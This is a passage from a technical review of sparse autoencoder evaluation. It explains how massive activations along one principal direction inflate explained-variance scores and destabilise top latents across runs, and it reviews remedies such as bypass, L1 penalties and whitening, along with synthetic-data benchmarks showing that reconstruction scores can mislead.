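Noise affects JumpReLU differently because JumpReLU doesn't fix the number of active latents. Each latent has its own threshold, so noise in one can't deactivate another. With weak noise, two passes share more than 80% of their active latents. Strong noise makes the SAE's sparsity hard to control. At the two highest noise levels, $L_0$ is well below the target of 256. According to Baker and Li, the noise pushes values below the thresholds faster than the sparsity term can lower the thresholds. At a noise level of 0.223, $L_0$ is instead 30% too high.

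These misses can create a misleading correlation between stable selection and good reconstruction. Baker and Li trained JumpReLU SAEs at ten noise levels, including four intermediate ones that the table omits. Across all ten, FVE and overlap have a correlation of 0.96, but this comes entirely from three SAEs whose sparsity had drifted. The other seven have an $L_0$ between 240 and 320. Among them, overlap stays between 0.708 and 0.724 while FVE ranges from 0.679 to 0.785, and the correlation is −0.55.

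The JumpReLU results also complicate the explanation for TopK. FVE and overlap correlate at 0.95 across the six TopK noise levels, which Baker and Li take as evidence that reconstruction suffers because the selection changes. But more noise also makes the values of the selected latents less accurate, which would lower FVE even if the selection never changed. At the weakest noise level, JumpReLU selects much the same latents each time and keeps its usual $L_0$, yet it loses 0.136 in FVE, nearly as much as TopK's 0.151.

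So at low noise, inaccurate values may cause most of the loss. The difference between the two losses grows to about 0.075 at a noise level of 0.135, the highest in the table at which JumpReLU still has its usual $L_0$. This growth suggests that unstable selection matters more as the noise increases. The comparison is rough because the two designs also differ in their auxiliary losses and in how they use the noise during training.

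For anyone who still wants a random sparse code, Baker and Li suggest making the choice of latents the random step and using training methods designed for random choices. In one existing design of this kind, a random gate determines whether a unit is active and a separate path sets its value, much like a Gated SAE with noise in the gate. Baker and Li did not train an SAE this way.

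## One dominant direction in the activations

In the middle layer of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, a TopK SAE with 64 active latents reaches an FVE of 0.9996, far above the 0.951 of the best SAE for GELU-1L. But nearly all of the variance in the Qwen activations lies along one direction, and the SAE leaves 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan report this in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They also found that this direction makes the SAE's most important latents differ between training runs, and that a small extra penalty mostly prevents this while hardly changing the FVE.

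### Massive activations

The direction comes from massive activations, a few entries in a model's activation vectors that can be 100,000 times as large as the others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in only two dimensions, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the text, so they act like a constant bias. The model doesn't work properly without them.

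*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces where the large values come from. Each attention or MLP block adds its output to the running activation vector, so a large value stays there until another block cancels it. In Qwen3-8B, the 14th of 72 blocks, an MLP, writes the massive values, and the 70th and 72nd add similarly large values with the opposite sign. In the affected dimensions, the 14th block's output grows with the square of its input's component along one particular direction, so only the few tokens whose inputs point that way produce massive values. The affected dimensions share this direction, so they spike together and in nearly fixed ratios.

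The fixed ratios matter for SAEs, because vectors whose large entries always have the same ratios all point in the same direction. That direction becomes the first principal component (PC1), the one along which the activations vary most. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower bound on how dominant it must be. Let $M$ be the squared length of the massive token's activation and $R$ the total squared length of all the others. The top direction captures at least as much squared length as any other direction, including the massive token's own. Along that one, the massive token contributes $M$ and the other tokens contribute some share $\alpha$ of $R$, so

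$$\text{share of the top direction} \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

If a text has 128 tokens and the first token's activation vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, then $M$ is 10,000, $R$ is 127, and the share is at least 98.7%, even with $\alpha = 0$. The theorem doesn't subtract the mean, whereas a variance does, but if the other tokens' vectors average to zero, the share of the variance is also about 98.7%.

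Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models and found values from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. This dominance results from training, since PC1's share in Pythia-160M rises from 10% after the first layer to 93% after the fourth but stays near 4% in untrained copies of the model. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the first token accounts for nearly all of PC1's share, which falls from about 97% to 4% and 3%, respectively, when that token is left out. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is still 99.7% without the first token.

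The models use this direction to help create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive most of the attention from many attention heads whatever the text is about. According to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, a head that attends to such a token adds almost nothing to the activations, so the sink allows the head to have little effect when it isn't needed. When Delisle and Tan replaced Qwen's component along PC1 with its average, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. In GPT-2, replacing the component with its average at each token position, instead of one overall average, left the loss almost unchanged, at 3.933 compared with 3.929. GPT-2's predictions therefore depend on the component, but the component contains very little information about the particular text.

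### Splitting the score in two

An SAE's error on a token has a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the total squared error. The same is true of the variance. Write $E_1$ and $V_1$ for the total error and variance along PC1, and $E_c$ and $V_c$ for the error and variance of everything else, which Delisle and Tan call the content. If $w_1 = V_1/(V_1 + V_c)$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

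$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{E_1 + E_c}{V_1 + V_c} = w_1\,\frac{E_1}{V_1} + (1 - w_1)\,\frac{E_c}{V_c} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, and less than 0.3% of the total error comes from that direction. The first term is therefore negligible, so content FVU is about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times total FVU. For Qwen, $w_1$ is 0.99888, which makes this factor about 890. Its content FVU of 0.330 corresponds to a total FVU of $0.00112 \times 0.330 \approx 0.00037$, or an FVE of 0.9996.

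| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVE | Content FVU | Content FVU divided by total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.9996 | 0.330 | 891.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.9956 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.9917 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.9914 | 0.227 | 26.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.9533 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.9333 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAE has the best FVE in the table and the worst content FVU. Cutting its content FVU by a third would raise its FVE by only about 0.0001, a tenth of the spread across seeds in GELU-1L.

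An earlier, smaller experiment, described in the research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, showed signs of this inflation. At $k = 8$, FVE rises from 0.81 in a middle layer of Pythia-70M to 0.96 in one of Pythia-410M, although the average cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions falls from 0.86 to 0.81. The larger model's activations have about 18 times the variance per token, and at least 85% of it lies along one direction. The reconstructions also harm the larger model's predictions more. At $k = 32$, that difference reversed with ten times as much training data, so it may be partly a result of undertraining. Each setting had only one seed.

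The content FVUs of Delisle and Tan's own SAEs are probably also higher than they need to be. The SAEs were trained on only 5 million distinct tokens and have four times as many latents as dimensions. Doubling the width on GPT-2 lowered content FVU from 0.149 to 0.131. But a better SAE would have nearly the same ratio between content FVU and total FVU, because that ratio depends almost entirely on the activations.

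### Different latents for the same direction

PC1 is well defined, but an SAE can rebuild it in many ways. Suppose an activation is $a v$, where $v$ is a vector of length 1 along PC1 and $a$ is positive. One latent with the direction $v$ and the value $a$ reconstructs it exactly. So do two latents with the directions

$$d_{+} = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_{-} = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

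where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $v$ and each latent has the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$. The parts along $u$ cancel, and the parts along $v$ add up to $a$. With $\theta = 60°$, each latent has the value $a$. A second SAE could do the same with a different perpendicular vector. Its reconstruction would also be perfect, but its two directions would have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with those of the first SAE.

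All these solutions have zero error and stay within the limit of 64 active latents. The TopK loss doesn't depend on the size of the latents' values, so it is the same for every solution. The solution an SAE learns can then depend on its initial weights and the order of its training data.

This argument covers only an isolated PC1 component, but the trained SAEs largely fit it. Delisle and Tan counted a latent as shared with another run if that run had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the latent's own was at least 0.7. They grouped latents by the squared cosine between their decoder direction and PC1. Latents with almost no alignment were shared at the usual rate for the whole dictionary, while those with intermediate alignment had sharing rates between 0% and 2.6%. Each model had between 38 and 106 of these intermediate latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles, or about 1%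 of its live latents. Latents that pointed mostly along PC1 recurred in every run, but five of the ten dictionaries had none.

Tiles are rare, but they make up most of the latents ranked as most important. Delisle and Tan measured a latent's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much the language model's loss increased. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. In five of the ten models, only 5% to 11% of the top 50 recurred.

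The pair of latents shows how a tile can seem so important. If we remove one of the two at $\theta = 60°$, the squared error is $a^2$, the same as if we had removed both. Three quarters of that error lies along $u$, a direction in which the activation has no component. At $\theta = 80°$ the error is $8.3a^2$, so removing one latent is much worse than removing both. Delisle and Tan found the same effect in real SAEs. They removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that was perpendicular to PC1, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. Across nine models, the resulting increase in loss was 71% to 107% of the increase from removing the whole latent.

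Some of the instability comes from measuring importance this way. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's active values with other active values of the same latent instead of zero, top-50 sharing was 83% in GPT-2 but still only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. Leaving the first token out of the importance ranking raised GPT-2's sharing from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. The two Gemma-2 models, in which PC1 is least dominant, don't have this problem. Their top 50 latents recur at rates of 87% and 92%, compared with 58% for their whole dictionaries.

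### A small penalty on the latents

The TopK loss is the same for a single latent along PC1 as for the two latents in the example. The single latent needs a value of $a$, while the two latents need a total of $a/\cos\theta$, which is $2a$ at 60°, so any positive L1 penalty favours the single latent. Delisle and Tan tested this by adding an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2, with five seeds for each penalty weight.

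| Penalty weight | Top-50 sharing | Dictionary-wide sharing | $L_0$ | Content FVU | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.00 | 0.1394 | 0.99516 |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 63.97 | 0.1389 | 0.99518 |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 63.80 | 0.1387 | 0.99518 |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.47 | 0.1387 | 0.99517 |

The most important latents go from almost entirely different between runs to almost entirely the same, while FVE changes by at most 0.00002. Content FVU falls by 0.5%, about twice its seed spread, and $L_0$ falls by 0.8%. Comparing the first and last rows only by reconstruction and sparsity would suggest that the penalty had no effect.

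The penalty does more than replace the tiles with one aligned latent. The number of latents with intermediate alignment rises from 65 to about 1,300 per run, and they still make up 73% of the top 50. However, most of them now recur, and the average cosine similarity of matched latents outside PC1 also rises, from 0.165 to 0.831. The penalty may favour solutions with little cancellation, whether or not they use a single latent for PC1.

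The result also depends on the training set-up. In another GPT-2 experiment, which clipped large gradients, the same penalty of 0.3 left only 53 latents alive, with an average of 0.05 active per token, and the SAE explained none of the content variance. On Pythia-1.4B, a penalty of 0.1 raised sharing from 10% to 94% with two seeds, but a penalty of 10 reduced $L_0$ to about 8 and more than doubled content FVU.

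Delisle and Tan also compared five selection rules. The table shows top-50 sharing, with the models ordered by PC1's dominance. For this test they ranked only the 1,500 latents with the largest mean squared values, so the TopK figures can differ from those based on the full rankings.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 33.0% | 32.0% | 47.0% | 97.0% |
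| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | 62.0% | 61.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 86.0% | 98.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10.0% | 18.0% | 26.0% | 15.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 9.0% | 9.5% | 14.5% | 87.0% | 96.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 63.0% | 95.0% |

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU became popular partly because they don't shrink activations the way an L1 penalty does. But avoiding this shrinkage may have a drawback, since in the table only the rule that penalizes the latents' values directly gives high sharing in every model.

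The Gated SAE helps test that explanation because its penalty applies to the gate and not to the values the decoder uses. On GPT-2, adding a penalty of 0.3 on those values raised sharing from 11% to 98% and lowered content FVU from 0.157 to 0.146, though $L_0$ also rose from 57 to 60. With a weaker penalty of 0.1, sharing reached 89% when the penalty's gradient updated only the parameters that set the values, and stayed at 10% when it updated only the shared encoder. Other Gated SAE results were erratic. On Pythia-6.9B, raising the gate penalty from 7 to 8 increased sharing from 15% to 77%, and one of the Qwen runs diverged.

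High sharing of latents between runs doesn't prove that the latents are features of the network, because a penalty can push every run toward the same wrong solution. L1, for example, favors solutions with a small total activation. Low sharing is stronger evidence of a problem, because if two runs reconstruct equally well with different directions, at least one of them has not found a faithful feature basis.

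Changing the initial weights also prevents tiling, but it makes reconstruction worse. Delisle and Tan started one GPT-2 latent along PC1 and then trained all the latents as usual. The median number of tiles fell from 65 to 1, and top-50 sharing rose from 5.5% to 68%. However, median content FVU rose from 0.149 to 0.165 (11% more unexplained variance), so a comparison of scores alone would favor the original initialization. The number of live latents also fell by about a quarter, which may be why reconstruction got worse.

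### Removing PC1 before training

Delisle and Tan's main remedy, which they call bypass, takes PC1 out of the SAE's job. They subtract the mean $\mu$ from each activation, remove its component along PC1, and train the SAE on what is left. Afterwards they add the removed component back:

$$\hat{x} = \mu + \big(v \cdot (x - \mu)\big)\,v + \mathrm{SAE}\Big(x - \mu - \big(v \cdot (x - \mu)\big)\,v\Big)$$

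The language model still receives the large values that it needs for its attention sinks, but the SAE no longer has to reconstruct them.

| Model | Content FVU with bypass | Reduction in content FVU | Top-50 sharing before | Top-50 sharing after | Reduction in damage to the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.218 | 33.9% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 43.8% |
| GPT-2 | 0.137 | 2.2% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 8.3% |
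| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.243 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.223 | 1.6% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.206 | 1.2% | 87.0% | 93.5% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.215 | 0.8% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 2.8% |

Bypass improves reconstruction substantially only for Qwen, because it frees many more of that model's SAE latents on ordinary tokens. On these tokens, the standard Qwen SAE uses 27 of its 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1, while the GPT-2 SAE uses only about 3. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen all use about 63 latents this way, which leaves almost none for the content, but these tokens make up less than 3% of the total.

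Bypass also uses one extra number per token, the component along PC1. To check whether the extra number explains the improvement, Delisle and Tan trained bypass SAEs with 63 latents plus that number. Qwen kept 99.4% of its gain in content reconstruction, and the three other models they tested kept 68% to 80%.

Excluding latents with a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with PC1 from the importance ranking avoids most of the sharing problem without retraining. The top 50 remaining latents in the affected models recur at rates of 77.5% to 96%, and the filter removes at most 4% of the live latents. The standard SAEs had therefore already learned many reproducible latents, but the tiles ranked above them.

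The new rankings are also more useful for changing a model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan picked five latents from each top 50 and edited them to make the model switch between "is" and "are", as if the subject of the sentence had changed between singular and plural. With the standard ranking, the edits never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With bypass, the success rates were 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0%, and excluding the aligned latents from the standard ranking gave 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was about 64% whichever ranking they used.

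The benefit was smaller in other tests. When classifiers used 20 latents to label texts, the average differences in accuracy between standard and bypass SAEs were less than one percentage point. Bypass made the top latents easier to describe in words in the five most affected models tested, but harder in Llama-3.1-8B.

PC1 explains why the top-ranked latents fail to recur between training runs, but most of the disagreement between runs has another cause. Across whole dictionaries, the sharing rate was between 44% and 68% with or without bypass. Adding bypass lowered it slightly in GPT-2, from 46.6% to 44.3%, and raised it in Qwen, from 47.8% to 61.4%. The effect of PC1 also depends on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 latents recur without correction.

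### Whitening and other input scaling

Whitening is a less targeted way to reduce PC1's influence. It rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that every direction has the same variance:

$$z = D^{-1/2} E^{\top} (x - \mu)$$

Here the columns of $E$ are the principal components and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds their variances. Implementations typically add a small constant to each variance, because dividing by a variance near zero would greatly amplify noise.

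Delisle and Tan tested three kinds of preprocessing on Qwen, including whitening with bypass, using three seeds each. They reversed the preprocessing before scoring, so the scores below are for the original activations. The last column gives the language model's loss when it runs on the reconstructed activations.

| Preprocessing | FVE | Content FVU | Language model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99960 | 0.323 | 2.505 |
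| Bypass, 63 latents plus PC1 | 0.99975 | 0.202 | 2.465 |
| Whitening | 0.99904 | 0.196 | 2.465 |
| Equal length for every token | 0.99941 | 0.474 | 2.656 |
| No massive tokens in training | 0.685 | 253 | 2.866 |

Whitening lowers content FVU by 39% but makes the total error 2.4 times as large. The formula for total FVU implies that about three quarters of the whitened SAE's error lies along PC1, even though the error there is less than 0.1% of PC1's variance. This error does little harm, since the language model predicts text as well with the whitened SAE as with bypass. Whitening has a lower FVE than both no preprocessing and equal length, even though it gives a much better language model loss than either.

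Whitening and bypass may give such similar results on Qwen because they do nearly the same thing there. Delisle and Tan set the added constant to one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. The other 3,583 directions together have only about eleven times that much variance, so at most about eleven of them can exceed the constant. Whitening therefore multiplies nearly all of them by almost the same number, and its main effect is to shrink PC1 by a factor of about 100 relative to the rest. On the three other models in this comparison, whitening changed content FVU by less than 2%.

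Rescaling every token's activation vector to the same length doesn't help on Qwen, because PC1 dominates even among vectors of ordinary length and still dominates afterward.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening with more training data, on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Whitening lowered explained variance from 0.837 to 0.794 for TopK SAEs and from 0.813 to 0.772 for ReLU SAEs, so unexplained variance rose by roughly a quarter. These scores come from SAEBench, which has averaged a separate ratio for each token, so they may not be comparable with Delisle and Tan's. Whitening also raised the accuracy of single-latent classifiers from about 0.755 to 0.81 for both kinds of SAE.

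They also report much larger gains for ReLU SAEs on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, including a 372% rise from 0.021 to 0.098. But Chanin advises against using either test, and the TopK SAEs showed no significant change on them. The classifier result is therefore the best evidence that whitening improves the latents. It is also a clear case of FVE falling while another measure improves.

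Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening worsens reconstruction because it gives equal weight to every direction, including noisy ones. But they say they reverse the whitening before computing the reconstruction loss. If so, the loss gives each direction its original weight, and a TopK SAE with whitened input can represent the same functions as one with unwhitened input. Whitening, like the pre-encoder bias, would then affect the result mainly by changing how the SAE trains.

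Xiao and Wilson (2026) show in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* that the best scaling depends on the data. They studied the readout, the last linear step of a network, which turns activations into a score for each possible output. If the readout multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, and an SAE trains on the output scores, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the loss as an equal error in the second. The first direction then dominates the loss, much as PC1 does.

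One experiment used artificial data generated from known directions and measured how closely an SAE's directions matched them. When the data were sparse before the scaling, removing the scaling raised the match from 0.503 to 0.836. When the data were sparse after the scaling, removing it lowered the match from 0.836 to 0.482. The SAE's directions matched best in the coordinates in which the data were originally sparse. Nobody knows which coordinates those are for a language model, so equalizing the variance could make an SAE's directions match the network's features better or worse.

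The scaling also affects which SAE appears to reconstruct better. On three small language models, Xiao and Wilson evaluated every SAE on both the output scores and the activations without the readout's scaling. SAEs trained without the scaling had higher average explained variance on the unscaled activations in all 18 settings, while those trained on the output scores did better on the output scores in 17 of the 18.

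### Scoring the same dictionary in different ways

Preprocessing can change the FVE of an already trained SAE. Gao and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2 scale every activation to the same length before encoding. When Delisle and Tan scored one of these SAEs, content FVU was 1.03 times total FVU on the scaled activations and 10.9 times total FVU on the original ones. Scaling shrinks the massive tokens, so PC1 accounts for little of the variance in the scaled activations.

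The ratio varies widely across other published dictionaries. Its median is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs from Google for its Gemma 3 models, and between 1.02 and 1.05 for the older Gemma Scope and for Llama Scope. For Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, it is 98.8 when the test includes every token. The developers of Qwen Scope excluded tokens with extreme activations from training but did not publish the cut-off. Delisle and Tan therefore removed tokens whose activations were more than five times as long as the median, about 0.8% of the total, and rescored the same SAEs.

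| Layer | $k$ | FVE on all tokens | FVE without the longest 0.8% | Content FVU without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | −0.021 | 0.760 | 0.247 |
| 7 | 100 | −0.103 | 0.792 | 0.214 |
| 18 | 50 | 0.775 | 0.671 | 0.337 |
| 18 | 100 | 0.851 | 0.723 | 0.283 |

Leaving out fewer than 1% of tokens raises FVE by up to 0.90 in layer 7 and lowers it by more than 0.10 in layer 18, although the SAE's output on the remaining tokens is the same either way. In layer 7, the SAE with $k = 100$ scores lower than the one with $k = 50$ when all tokens are included, but higher when those few are left out.

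FVE can also depend on the length of the test texts. Delisle and Tan scored a published SAE for Pythia-160M on pieces of 128 tokens and on pieces of 2,049. FVE fell from 0.976 on the short pieces to 0.881 on the long ones, although content FVU improved slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178. Massive activations in this model occur largely at the start of a text, so they make up a smaller share of the tokens in longer pieces. PC1's share of the variance therefore fell from 88% to 33%, and much less of the score came from a direction that the SAE reconstructs easily.

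## Synthetic data with known features

Delisle and Tan showed that two training runs learned different directions, but could not tell which run, if either, had found the directions the language model uses. Researchers can check this only on data they have made themselves. They choose a set of feature directions, sum random combinations of them to make artificial activations, train an SAE on these and compare its dictionary with the directions they chose. In such tests, some SAEs explain two thirds of the variance while finding almost none of the features, and a correct dictionary can explain less variance than an incorrect one.

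### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation is

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

where $f_i$ is a feature direction of length 1, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength, usually close to 1. The features are independent, and about 20 are active at a time.

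The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an $L_0$ of 20, so they had one latent for every feature and, on average, enough active latents for every active feature. Korznikov and colleagues compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. I use their main threshold and count a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one decoder direction is above 0.8.

In one of the two synthetic data sets, every feature is active on 0.625% of samples. In the other, feature frequencies range from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000 and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the share of features recovered.

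| SAE | Equal frequencies | Unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

When the features were equally frequent, BatchTopK and JumpReLU each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. When the frequencies were unequal, the three weaker designs explained about 71%. SAEs on real activations often explain around 80%, so someone who didn't know the true features wouldn't find either score alarming.

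Comparing FVE between designs might still have singled out TopK. Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four designs on data from *SynthSAEBench*, where features are correlated and about 34 are active at a time. TopK had the highest FVE on this data and the closest match to the true features, measured by the average cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest latent.

| SAE | FVE, $k = 20$ | Match, $k = 20$ | FVE, $k = 100$ | Match, $k = 100$ |
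|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

At $k = 20$, BatchTopK's FVE is 0.098 lower than TopK's, so BatchTopK leaves almost twice as much variance unexplained as TopK. The four designs rank in the same order by FVE as by match. At $k = 100$ the order is the same except for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which are nearly tied on both measures. So FVE can help show which of several SAEs found more features, even when its absolute value is a poor guide to how many they found.

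TopK's lead is puzzling because on GELU-1L, BatchTopK left half as much variance unexplained as TopK, whereas here it leaves about twice as much. BatchTopK should also suit the artificial data better, because the number of active features varies between samples, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. And a BatchTopK SAE with the TopK SAE's weights would select mostly the same latents, so weights that work well for BatchTopK do exist.

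The difference therefore probably comes from training rather than from what BatchTopK can represent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's simpler selection may be more stable on this kind of data, but they don't expect its success to carry over to language models. A different learning rate or auxiliary loss might change the result.

### Reconstructing with the wrong directions

An SAE can reconstruct this data without the true features because it has so many directions to choose from. Among 3,200 random directions in the 100-dimensional space, the closest to any given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so one latent can account for about 12% of the vector's squared length. A second latent can then do the same for what is left, and so on.

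If all 20 steps worked equally well, they would account for about 92% of the squared length, since $0.88^{20} \approx 0.08$. If every step after the first were only half as effective, the total would still be about 73%. That is more than the trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained, and reaching it requires no knowledge of the features.

An ordinary SAE can't search like this, because it chooses all its latents in one pass. The Matching Pursuit SAE can. It picks the decoder direction $d$ with the largest projection onto the remaining error $r$, subtracts that part and repeats:

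$$r_{\text{new}} = r - (d \cdot r)\, d$$

On real language models, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct activations unusually well but score poorly on SAEBench. The experiments in *SynthSAEBench* may explain this, because there these SAEs used the small overlaps between features to improve reconstruction without learning the features themselves. A better search over latents can therefore raise FVE even when the dictionary doesn't match the true features.

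The overlaps also make it hard for an ordinary encoder to detect whether a feature is present. Suppose a latent's encoder row points exactly along its feature. When the feature is active, it adds about 1 to the latent's value, but the other active features add random interference with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Interference alone pushes the value above 1 on about 1.5% of samples. The feature is active on only 0.625% of samples, and the value is above 1 on about half of those. With a threshold of 1, the latent would therefore activate incorrectly about five times for every correct activation.

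With that many mistakes, the correct dictionary doesn't have the large reconstruction advantage it would have with a perfect encoder. But the crowding can't fully explain the failures, since TopK found nearly every feature in the same data.

### Why frequent features come first

When the frequencies are unequal, the SAEs recover almost exclusively the most frequent features. The squared-error loss explains much of this. A feature with a strength of about 1 that is active on a share $p$ of samples contributes roughly $p$ to the total variance. Leaving it out adds about 1 to the squared error on each of those samples and nothing on the others, which averages to about $p$. Omitting the most frequent feature in this data therefore increases the loss about 20,000 times as much as omitting the rarest.

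Because the frequencies cover 4.3 powers of ten and are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the most frequent share $r$ of the features contributes about

$$1 - 10^{-4.3\,r}$$

of the variance. The most frequent 7% of features contribute half of it, and the most frequent 9% contribute 59%. The most frequent 43% contribute 98.6%. An SAE could reconstruct only those features, miss more than half of the true dictionary and still have an FVE of almost 0.99.

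The SAEs had a spare latent for every rare feature, but a latent can reduce the error more by helping to reconstruct common combinations of other features. The rarest feature is active once in 316,000 samples. With the same interference as before, a latent for it with a threshold of 1 would activate by mistake thousands of times for every correct activation. Raising the threshold would remove most of the mistakes, but also most of the correct activations.

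The Matryoshka SAE differed from BatchTopK and JumpReLU more in which features it found than in how many. It recovered slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones. The bias towards frequent features is a problem for interpretability because a rarely active feature may still have a large effect on the model's behavior when it is active.

### When the SAE has too few active latents

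Korznikov and colleagues' main experiment used independent features and the correct $L_0$. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used correlated features and varied the $L_0$. They found that an SAE with too few active latents mixes features, which improves its reconstruction.

Their smallest example has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is active on 40% of samples, so the true $L_0$ is 2. Feature 0 tends to be active together with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an $L_0$ of 2 learned all five features perfectly.

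Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then set $L_0$ to 1.8 and started the SAE from the correct dictionary. Training moved the SAE away from that dictionary, mixing some of feature 0's direction into each of the latents for features 1 to 4. When they reversed the correlations, so that feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were active, those latents took on a negative amount of feature 0's direction instead.

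A simplified calculation shows where the mixing comes from. Suppose every active feature has a strength of 1, and feature 0 is active on half of the samples that contain feature 1 and a third of those that don't. These numbers fit the overall frequency of 40%. An $L_0$ of 1.8 means that one active feature in ten gets no latent. If the SAE leaves features out at random, 2,500 samples divide as follows.

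| | Feature 0 has a latent | Feature 0 is left out | Feature 0 is absent | Best amount of feature 0 to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 samples with feature 1 | 450 | 50 | 500 | 0.091 |
| 1,500 samples without feature 1 | 450 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.048 |

The last column answers a simple question: if the SAE could add a fixed amount $a$ of feature 0 to every reconstruction in a row, which amount would be best? Where feature 0 has its own latent, that latent can shrink to compensate, so the addition does no harm. For the first row, the remaining error is

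$$50(1-a)^2 + 500a^2$$

which is smallest at $a = 50/550$, or about 0.091.

The decoder bias can only add the same 0.048 to every sample. The latent for feature 1 can add more when feature 1 is present, by including an extra 0.043 of feature 0 in its direction. If the two features were uncorrelated, the best amount would be the same in both rows and the bias would be enough. If they were negatively correlated, the extra amount would be negative. This matches the pattern in the trained SAEs.

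In this calculation, mixing lowers the error by less than 1% compared with using the bias alone. The incentive to mix features grows when the SAE is further from the true sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger example has 50 features and a true $L_0$ of 11. With $L_0$ set to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE with the correct directions and the same $L_0$ had an error of 4.88, so it left 79% more variance unexplained. At an $L_0$ of 1 or 2, the incorrect dictionaries explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one.

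Part of this gap comes from the decoder bias rather than from mixing. The correct SAE's biases were fixed at zero, whereas the trained SAE could use its decoder bias to add back the average of what it left out. If the missing features were spread over all 50 in proportion to their frequency, a bias could have lowered the correct SAE's error by roughly 0.7, or about a third of the gap, but the correct SAE would still have scored clearly worse.

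This is a serious problem for the usual way of comparing SAEs, in which researchers plot reconstruction against $L_0$ and prefer the design with the better curve. On such a plot, a new training method that found exactly the right features could look worse than existing methods at low $L_0$.

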